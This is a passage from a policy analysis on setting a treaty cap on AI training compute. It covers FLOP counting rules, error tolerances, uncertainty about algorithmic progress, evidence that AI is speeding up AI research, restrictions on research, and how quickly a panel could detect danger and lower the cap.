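**Repeated work.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Forum and the Commission both exclude the repeated operations because they don't improve the model. Repeating the whole prediction step would add two operations to the usual six, increasing the count by a third. A hardware count can include the repeated operations by accident, since the chips did perform them.

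**Abandoned runs.** The Frontier Model Forum does not count compute spent on model versions that the developer discards. The Commission leaves out experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them. But the draft treaty's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which a developer trains many versions with different settings and keeps the best. If ten versions took equal compute, the total under the treaty could be ten times the total under the Forum's rule. The treaty would need to make clear whether discarded versions count. No source gives a typical factor by which abandoned runs increase the total.

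Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this text, unless the text is publicly accessible. The count includes text the developer rejects, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer uses 10, all 100 count. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical text and report different totals, depending on whether the text was public. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, reports that synthetic data made up about 25% of the pretraining compute for phi-4, a model known for using an unusually large amount of it. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its own totals.

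In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at a task, known as rollouts, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six. If the developer uses every attempt, a count that covers only the learning misses a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token used for learning, so the same count misses more than three quarters. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its rule for synthetic data suggests that rejected attempts should count too, but it doesn't mention them.

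How much this matters depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training used probably less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for o1, and about a fifth as much for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. xAI indicated that Grok 4's reasoning training used as much compute as its pretraining. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. Epoch AI calls this compute substantial but gives no figure.

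When a student model is distilled from a teacher, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. One student distilled from BERT took 3% as much compute to train as BERT did, so including BERT's training would multiply the student's total by about 34. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the teacher counts. The exclusion covers only the teacher's training, and the rule on synthetic data may not apply if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text.

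The next table shows how much each choice can change a total and how much time an undercount of that size would take off the margin at g = 10.

| Choice | Forum | Commission | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Time at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 8-bit operations in full, not as half | In full | In full | 2 | 0.30 | 4 months |
| Including repeated work | No | No | Up to 1.3 | 0.12 | 6 weeks |
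| Including synthetic data (phi-4) | Not addressed | Yes, unless public | 1.25 | 0.10 | 5 weeks |
| Including reinforcement learning (o1) | Not addressed | Yes | Under 1.1 | 0.04 | 2 weeks |
| The same (R1-Zero) | Not addressed | Yes | 1.2 | 0.08 | 4 weeks |
| The same (Grok 4) | Not addressed | Yes | 2 | 0.30 | 4 months |
| Including the teacher's training (BERT) | Not addressed | No | 34 | 1.5 | 18 months |

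Most of these choices matter little by themselves. The exception is how to count the teacher's compute, which the parties would do better to settle openly than to leave to whoever writes the accounting rules.

### Tolerances and what they cost in time

The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This margin covers every source of error, including the difficulty of estimating a run before it has finished. Developers must also document their assumptions. The Forum accepts simplifications in the calculation that together change the total by less than 5%, but this limit doesn't cover other sources of error.

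| True total compared with the reported one | Orders of magnitude | Time lost at g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 0.02 | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 days |
| 30% higher | 0.11 | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.1 years | 12 months | 7 months |
| 31 times | 1.5 | 3.1 years | 18 months | 10 months |

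A treaty could avoid even the six weeks by requiring a developer's estimate plus the tolerance to stay below the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a tolerance of 30%, developers could not plan a run above 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. They would lose about a quarter of the permitted compute, but could recover some of it by counting more carefully.

The tolerance helps only if developers respect it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, like the United States under Biden's order, relied on the companies' own figures and set up no independent technical way to check them.

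### Random errors and shared bias

Some counting errors differ from run to run. One developer overestimates utilisation, for example, while another underestimates how many tokens it will need. Such errors partly cancel out when researchers study a trend across many models, but a cap fails if even one dangerous run gets through. The panel therefore has to allow for the largest undercount it thinks likely, even if the average error is zero.

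A counting error that changes every run's total by the same proportion doesn't affect the margin. Suppose a rule leaves out some kind of work and so records only 80% of the compute in any run. If the true danger point is 10^26 FLOP, the panel will record it as 8 × 10^25, and a developer who reports 10^24 will have used 1.25 × 10^24. The danger point is 80 times the permitted run in both the recorded and the true figures, a margin of 1.9 orders of magnitude. The parties therefore don't need a perfect definition of training compute, but they do need to use the same one for the cap and the danger point.

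An undercount cancels out only if the uncounted share of compute is the same in later models as in those used to locate the danger point. Suppose a rule ignored reinforcement learning, and the panel located the danger point using models whose reinforcement learning took 10% as much compute as their pretraining. If later developers used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a run reported as 10^24 FLOP would have used 2 × 10^24. The margin would be smaller than the panel thought by log10(2 / 1.1), or 0.26 orders of magnitude, which is about three months at g = 10. The uncounted share can change quickly. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute.

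If some training compute went uncounted, models would seem to reach the same capability with less compute. A panel that kept measuring progress would notice part of this effect and lower the cap, though it would mistake the uncounted compute for algorithmic progress.

Mixing two counting rules can also create a bias. If a panel took the danger point from a database that leaves out synthetic data and applied the cap to totals that include it, the cap would be slightly stricter than intended. The opposite combination would make it looser.

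### Developers' own counts and outsiders' estimates

A developer knows the size of its model, the number of training tokens and the hours its chips ran, so a 30% error margin is a modest requirement. Outsiders usually lack at least one of these facts. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes by 90% confidence interval: within a factor of 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones.

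Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the details of its training come from secondhand reports. That label may overstate the uncertainty about compute, since it reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and training data is least certain. If OpenAI did use 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 30–50% utilisation, training took between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This range spans less than a factor of two and includes the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the reports are true.

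When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses the curve to infer the new model's compute from its scores. These estimates are useful in a database, but using them to set a cap is dangerous because a developer with unusually good methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. A panel that relied on such an estimate would therefore set the danger point too high when progress had been fastest. Using the estimates to measure algorithmic progress would also be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of studies that relate compute to test scores.

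Errors in outside estimates matter most when a panel first estimates the danger point, because companies say least about their largest runs. For example, the floor of 2.7 orders of magnitude above MIRI's proposed cap depends on an outside estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. If that estimate is three times too high, the floor falls to 2.2, and if it is ten times too high, to 1.7. At g = 10, the cap would then hold for about six months less than the panel expected in the first case and a year less in the second.

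The parties could remove most of this error before the cap took effect by requiring companies to declare the compute of their largest existing models, counted both ways. Cloud companies' records would provide a partial check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that the total compute a customer used is an upper bound on any single run. The bound is loose for a company that spends most of its compute on experiments. If the final training run takes a tenth of the total, the bound is ten times too high.

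Meters built into the chips would be better, but they won't be ready soon. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Ansari considers these too easy to tamper with because they were designed for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Few of the margins considered for a cap would last that long at g = 10.

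### Counting error beside the rest of the margin

| What the margin has to cover | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| A developer's own count, accurate to within 30% | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning growing outside the count | 0.3 |
| An outsider's estimate of a large run | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| One year of algorithmic progress at g = 10 | 1.0 |
| One new kind of post-training enhancement | 1 to 2 |

When developers report their own figures under a common rule, counting error is one of the smallest parts of the margin. A year of progress at g = 10 uses up almost nine times as much of the margin as the Commission's 30% tolerance does. Negotiators who cut that tolerance to 5% would gain about five weeks, and starting one review late could cancel the gain. But an error in an outsider's estimate can use up as much of the margin as a year or more of progress. Access to the companies' records would therefore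 help a treaty body far more than a tighter tolerance.

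## Sizing the margin when the future rate is uncertain

A cap based on the central estimate of g has about an even chance of failing early, because the true rate is as likely to be above that estimate as below it. Ho's best guess for g is 10, which uses up one order of magnitude of margin a year. Suppose the danger point is 10^27 FLOP and the parties want the cap to hold for two years. At g = 10 they need a margin of two orders of magnitude, so they set the cap at 10^25. The cap fails after 22 months if g turns out to be 12, and after 14 months if g is 50, the top of Ho's 80% interval. If g is only 2, the cap lasts more than six years, but that possibility doesn't help the parties if g is above 10.

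### A rule for the size of the margin

The parties can instead plan for a rate that the true one probably won't exceed:

margin = years to cover × a high percentile of log10(g) + reserve for jumps + counting error

The true value of log10(g) has a 90% chance of being below its 90th percentile. Ho's 80% interval for g runs from 2 to 50, with a 10% chance on each side, so the 90th percentile of g is 50 and that of log10(g) is 1.7. At that rate, the margin for two years of progress is 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 orders of magnitude instead of 2.0. For a danger point of 10^27 FLOP, the cap falls from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

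| Chance that progress alone doesn't break the cap within two years | g to plan for | Orders of magnitude a year | Margin | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10^25 |
| 80% | 29 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 90% | 50 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 95% | 79 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 99% | 190 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3 × 10^22 |

Ho gave only a best guess and an 80% interval, so the rows for 80%, 95% and 99% assume that log10(g) is normally distributed. A mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.55 fit Ho's figures.

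The right percentile depends on how much worse it is to have too little margin than too much. By a standard result in inventory theory, if running one newspaper short costs a shopkeeper nine times as much as having one left over, the shopkeeper should stock enough to meet demand 90% of the time. In the same way, the 90th percentile is right for parties who think that each missing order of magnitude is nine times as bad as each unnecessary one. Someone who believes that a failed cap could lead to human extinction would put the ratio far higher and want the 99th percentile or beyond, though nobody has good evidence about percentiles that high.

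Ho's rate covers all training, including post-training, so it already includes some jumps, and adding the other two terms to the full rate would count those jumps twice. If reasoning models contributed 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, as assumed earlier, steady progress accounts for the other 1.3 at the 90th percentile. A two-year margin then needs 2.6 for steady progress, 1.0 for a jump and 0.1 for a developer's counting error, a total of 3.7, which puts the cap at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A one-year margin needs 2.4, well above the 1.7 for progress alone, because a jump of the full 1.0 can happen however short the period is.

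Adding up pessimistic figures gives somewhat more than 90% protection, because the pessimistic cases are unlikely to all happen at once. But the rule depends on knowing the danger point. If the panel located it using an outsider's estimate of a company's compute, the counting error could be ten times larger.

### Whether one fast year means another

Multiplying the 90th percentile by the number of years assumes that if the first year is fast, the others will be too. If each year's rate were instead an independent draw from Ho's distribution, fast years would partly cancel out slow ones. The uncertainty would then grow with the square root of time, and progress over T years would need a margin of

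T × 1.0 + √T × 0.7

| Years to cover | Margin if the rate persists | Cap (FLOP) | Margin if yearly rates are independent | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.7 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 × 10^23 | 3.0 | 10^24 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 × 10^18 | 6.6 | 3 × 10^20 |

It is closer to the truth to assume that errors in the estimated rate persist from year to year. Ho's interval is wide mostly because the past rate is uncertain, and only partly because the rate varies from year to year. For example, if researchers have misjudged how much capability a developer gains from more compute, their estimate of g will be wrong in the same direction every year. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two years, the two-year margin would be 3.2.

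One advantage of a persistent rate is that the panel can learn from it. If the panel measures a g of 50 in the first year, it can expect a similar g in the second and recommend a lower cap. If the rates were independent, it could learn nothing about the second year's rate from the first.

Both versions assume that the distribution stays the same from year to year. If AI research itself is speeding up, the parties have to add up a different rate for each year. If log10(g) is 1.0 in the first year and 2.0 in the second, two years would use up 3.0 orders of magnitude of margin, even if the panel's estimate was exactly right when the cap took effect.

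### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Several findings from 2026 suggest that intervals based on earlier data may already be out of date. The most striking is that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures Pachocki had published for 13 models, choosing the breakpoint that best fit the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

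OpenAI would have needed more than three years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old pace, but would need about five months at the new one. By the illustrative scaling law used earlier, that reduction takes between 0.3 and 1.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, depending on the loss that a perfect model would still have. Effective compute would then be growing by 0.6 to 3.7 orders of magnitude a year. If physical compute is growing fivefold a year, it accounts for 0.7 of those orders of magnitude, so algorithmic progress could be anywhere from zero to a thousandfold a year. The break is a warning, but nobody can calculate g from it without knowing how much compute OpenAI used for each model.

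The break may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, just as the slope changed, the company produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used chips that it had been unable to put to good use. gw offers this as the baseline against which to judge any more dramatic explanation.

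If gw is right, the fair comparison is an average over the whole period. From early 2024 to late 2026, the two fitted lines give a fall of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old slope. But this explanation is only partly reassuring for a cap, because a panel that had watched OpenAI's loss through 2024 and 2025 would have seen slow progress and chosen a small margin while the company was accumulating methods that it later applied all at once. The reserve for jumps therefore has to cover discoveries that companies have made but not yet applied, as well as new ones.

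The measurement may be at fault. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models learn from more code than older ones did. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for open-weight models, which weakens that objection.

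Broader capability scores show no matching break. Techkoll notes that METR's explanation, which concerns how well models use several output tokens, comes from a note that received less review than METR's usual reports.

Epoch AI's tests for acceleration give some evidence on whether the rate has settled or is still rising. For each of four measures of capability, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which suggests that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace. However, several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't say how fast progress would be afterward. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics,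 and progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The tests also date from April 2026, too early to include most of that year's models.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI itself could raise g by doing more of the research that improves AI. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

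The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than its competitors' models.

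Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If METR is right, g could be much higher than before. Suppose that before the acceleration physical compute grew fivefold a year and g was 10. Effective compute was growing by 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. If capability rises in step with orders of magnitude of effective compute, a 1.4-fold speed-up in capability means that effective compute now grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. Physical compute still provides 0.7 of that, so better methods must provide the other 1.7, which makes g about 50.

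| Speed-up | METR's basis for it | Orders of magnitude a year from better methods | g | Margin for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.7 | 48 | 3.4 |
| 1.9 | Anthropic's models | 2.5 | 340 | 5.1 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 4.2 | 17,000 | 8.5 |

The last two rows probably overstate how fast the danger point is falling. Scores on the index also rise when a company spends more on reinforcement learning, lets its models reason for longer or trains them on tasks like those in the tests. Anthropic's physical compute also may not have grown fivefold. But even the modest figure of 1.4 puts the current rate near the top of Ho's interval. So a rate that seemed cautious in February 2026 may have been the actual rate by October.

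METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this figure highly uncertain. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. A treaty panel would need the redacted evidence to estimate g, and companies would have the same reason to withhold it.

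Other estimates of AI's contribution start from Anthropic's output of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the lines are as good and as concise as before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which predates METR's visit to Anthropic, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

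AI assistance may not be the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, observes that the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled that year, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for all of that change. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up a second time.

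This explanation fits the timing well, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, but if AI-run research was the cause, the pace should keep increasing as the models improve. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

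The panel can allow for both possibilities before it knows which is right. If it gives a 90% chance to Ho's distribution and a 10% chance to one in which log10(g) is higher by 1.0, the 90th percentile of the combined distribution is 1.9 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.7. If it gives the faster distribution a 30% chance, the 90th percentile is 2.3. Two years of progress would then need a margin of 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the cap would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

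### Why progress might not run away

There is good reason to doubt that AI systems can raise g without limit, because coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents do it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. The rest is choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean, though AI may come to do more of this too.

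Research is also hard to do in parallel. A thousand AI researchers who start work on the same day won't do in a week what one could do in 19 years. Many would have the same idea, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. If progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast.

The third limit is computing power for experiments. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, g would stay at 1.35 if staff grew 1.6-fold a year but compute for experiments stopped growing. By the same formula, even if research labour grew tenfold every year, g would eventually be only about 4. So AI researchers might not raise g above the rates already measured if a treaty froze the total compute available for research, but a cap on single training runs would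 not be enough to limit g in this way.

These limits haven't visibly slowed Anthropic so far. According to the summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) A bottleneck could still appear at ten times the old pace, even though none was seen at twice that pace, but the parties can't count on one appearing before the margin runs out.

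### Slowing the research itself

The parties can also try to lower g. If research restrictions halved log10(g) across its whole range of possible values, its 90th percentile would fall from 1.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.85.

| | No restrictions | log10(g) halved |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for two years | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Cap for two years (FLOP) | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Margin for five years | 8.5 | 4.2 |
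| Cap for five years (FLOP) | 3 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^22 |

This would allow a cap 50 times higher over two years, and over five years it would replace an impossible cap with one that is severe but feasible.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and give three reasons for doing it here. The first is steady algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks threefold each year, until they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The second is the danger of a sudden jump in progress. The third is that somebody might develop a kind of AI that doesn't use today's large neural networks and needs far less computation, in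 which case no cap on training compute would help. The agreement could extend its restrictions to such alternatives if they began to look promising.

The restrictions are meant to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for AI built for one purpose, such as driving a car. Countries would check on each other through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look at the methods used in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. If a run used a method that wasn't on the approved list, somebody had presumably done forbidden research to find it.

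Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. The sizing rule supports this for small margins but not for large ones. At the 90th percentile of Ho's interval, a margin of one order of magnitude lasts seven months, while a margin of 3.4 lasts two years. If g has reached 340, the value in the table on Anthropic's acceleration, 3.4 orders of magnitude last only 16 months. Barnett's conclusion is most secure for a cap meant to last many years, as Scher and colleagues want, because no practical initial margin would last that long without slower progress.

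The main objection is that research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a few people with a modest computer can develop a new idea, while a training run needs a building full of specialised hardware. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to a country that refuses to have them tracked, and that a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is unlikely to show them its secret research programmes. Even a government with no such programme would struggle to prove it. Once researchers have discovered a better method, nobody can make them forget it, so Barnett classes the effect of algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

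In favour of the restrictions, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them for a secret project unnoticed. This argument is more convincing for new model designs than for training data. Patel and Han found that the larger share of the gains in small models came from better data, including wider collection of web pages and better extraction and filtering of their text. Far more people can do that work, and much of it resembles what search engines and archives already do.

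The restrictions still help when verification is poor, but the parties should allow for the chance that they fail when sizing the margin. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the restrictions halve log10(g) and a 20% chance that they have no effect. The 90th percentile of log10(g) is then 1.09 orders of magnitude a year, and the cap for two years is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the cap the parties could set if the restrictions were fully reliable, and more than 15 times the cap they could set without restrictions.

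AI-run research threatens the restrictions more than secret laboratories do. Inspectors can interview human researchers, notice when they disappear from public life and offer them protection if they report a violation, but these methods don't work on copies of a model running in a data centre. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at people to be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems could make rapid progress simply by running. By his definition such a model would be catastrophically dangerous, so inspectors would have to check all chip use for AI research or ensure that chips run only approved models.

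Existing models may already be close to that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. If a treaty takes several years to negotiate, the more difficult kind of monitoring could therefore be necessary from the start.

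Leaving research unrestricted would be risky even without automation. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan warned that companies held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods. A cap on compute would give them the same opportunity, along with the chips they could no longer use for their largest runs.

### Models that people already use safely

A margin based on the 90th percentile would forbid training models that people already use without harm. A cap of 4 × 10^23 FLOP is less than half the compute Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model in 2023, and a tenth of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1. A government might reasonably refuse to forbid a run the size of one that produced a harmless model three years ago.

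But the same compute produces a better model each year. Even at g = 3, a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2026 can do what would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 in mid-2023, which is close to the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If g is 50 for the two years the cap has to last, a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP will be enough to train the dangerous system by the end. The parties would forbid larger runs because of what developers could do with them by then, regardless of what such runs produced in the past.

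The proposals by Barnett and by Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing models, and the exceptions for specialised AI would let some useful new work continue. The objection is still partly right, because old models gradually go out of date and a cap this low would prevent developers from training new general models of the same size to replace them. The longer the cap has to last, the greater this loss would be.

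Parties who find the two-year cap too restrictive would do better to shorten the period it has to cover than to plan on a lower percentile. One year of progress at the 90th percentile needs a margin of 1.7 orders of magnitude, which puts the cap at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. Adding a reserve for one jump and the counting error would lower the cap to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still larger than GPT-3.5's training run. These caps are 50 and 20 times their two-year equivalents, respectively. Each would be as safe as its equivalent while it lasted, but the parties would have to be able to notice that the danger point was falling and bring a lower cap into force within the year.

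## Detecting danger and lowering the cap in time

A margin has to last from one lowering of the cap to the next. How long that takes depends on the interval between tests and on the response time, which runs from the first sign that the danger point has fallen to a lower cap in force. Suppose a panel tests every I years and each response takes R years. A cap based on today's test takes effect R years from now. It stays in force until the cap based on the next test replaces it, I + R years from now. The cap therefore has to be below the danger point measured today by at least

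margin = (I + R) × log10(g)

If the panel tests almost continuously, only the response time matters. At g = 10, a six-month response needs a margin of half an order of magnitude, and a three-year response needs three orders. For a danger point of 10^27 FLOP, an institution that responds in six months could set the cap at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while one that takes three years would need a cap of 10^24, about 300 times lower. The next table adds the interval between tests, still at g = 10.

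| Time between tests | Margin for a six-month response | Margin for a three-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Every month of delay uses up 0.08 orders of magnitude of margin, so the parties have to set the cap about 17% lower for each month their procedure takes. If they plan for a high percentile of g, each month uses up more. At g = 50, a three-year response needs a margin of 5.1 orders of magnitude, which would put the cap below 10^22 FLOP. The reserve for jumps is in addition to these figures.

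### From the first sign to the last run

A response has five steps. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| The sign reaches the panel | 1 month | 6 months |
| Tests confirm it | 2 months | 6 months |
| The parties decide | 1 month | 12 months |
| The new cap takes effect | 1 month | 6 months |
| Runs above the new cap stop | 1 month | 6 months |
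| Total | 6 months | 3 years |
| Margin used up at g = 10 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Finishing the tests in two months would be quick. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took eleven weeks and covered one company, which cooperated. A treaty panel would have to examine several companies, some of which might not cooperate.

It would also need staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its new powers were about to begin. No international equivalent exists yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the United States opposes international regulation.

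The last step, dealing with runs that have already started, is easy to overlook. If the new cap exempts them, a developer who began a 100-day run the day before can finish it, which uses up another 0.27 orders of magnitude of the margin at g = 10. If the cap applies to them, the treaty needs a rule for half-trained models. When the cap falls to a third of its old level, a run at the old limit that is halfway through has already exceeded the new cap, and its developer has a model that nobody is allowed to train again.

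Advance notice creates a similar problem. If the parties announce a lower cap six months ahead, every developer has time to start and finish a run at the old limit, using the methods that prompted the change. Notice periods are normal in treaties because industries need time to adapt, but here they encourage developers to start large runs before the lower cap takes effect.

### Why the sign must come before the model

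Lowering the cap forbids future training runs but doesn't retrieve the weights of existing models. If the panel's first sign of danger is a dangerous model, lowering the cap comes too late, however quickly it happens. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures.

The panel therefore has to act on weaker evidence, and a cap that works makes even that evidence scarce. Because the cap forbids training a dangerous model, the strongest new model is the full margin below the danger point, and the panel has to judge from it what a larger run would do.

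Tests of smaller models sometimes give little warning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how OpenAI's early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If arithmetic had been the dangerous ability and the cap had been 10^22 FLOP, tests of the best legal model might have shown almost nothing, even though the cap was only 0.3 orders of magnitude below the jump.

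Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. If a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That is true of the harm itself, but the panel needs warning signs and can use whichever measure changes first. It should give partial credit and test each step of a dangerous task separately, even if completing only some of the steps would harm nobody.

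### The monitored band as early warning

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires supervision of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which could provide such evidence. Before a run starts, developers must hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can test the finished model. These tests are meant partly to show whether the thresholds need to change.

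The band would let the panel measure g much better than outsiders can today, because the panel would know how much compute each run used. If a supervised run of 10^23 FLOP matches last year's run of 10^24, g is 10. The band is two orders of magnitude wide, so at that rate an ability that now requires a run at the cap will in two years require only a run at the bottom of the band, below which nobody checks.

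However, the band would show only part of the progress. Supervised runs may use only approved methods, so if somebody discovers a better method illegally, or a foreign laboratory keeps one secret, the danger point would fall without any model in the band improving. The panel might then measure a g close to 1 and conclude that the research ban was working. Scher and colleagues expect the band to keep the technical body only "(somewhat) up to date". To measure the progress that the band misses, the panel would have to train a few test models itself, using any unapproved methods that its inspectors or informants come across.

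It should also keep testing old models, because the band wouldn't reveal gains from new ways of prompting them.

The band could also speed up the response to danger, which may matter more than the measurements. Every run in it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. If one government sees a worrying sign, it can refuse every run above 10^22 FLOP from that day on, without persuading anyone to lower the cap. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. These powers could shorten the last step of a response from months to days.

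### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has the clearest rule for matching inspections to the time available. Conversion time is the IAEA's term for how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time.

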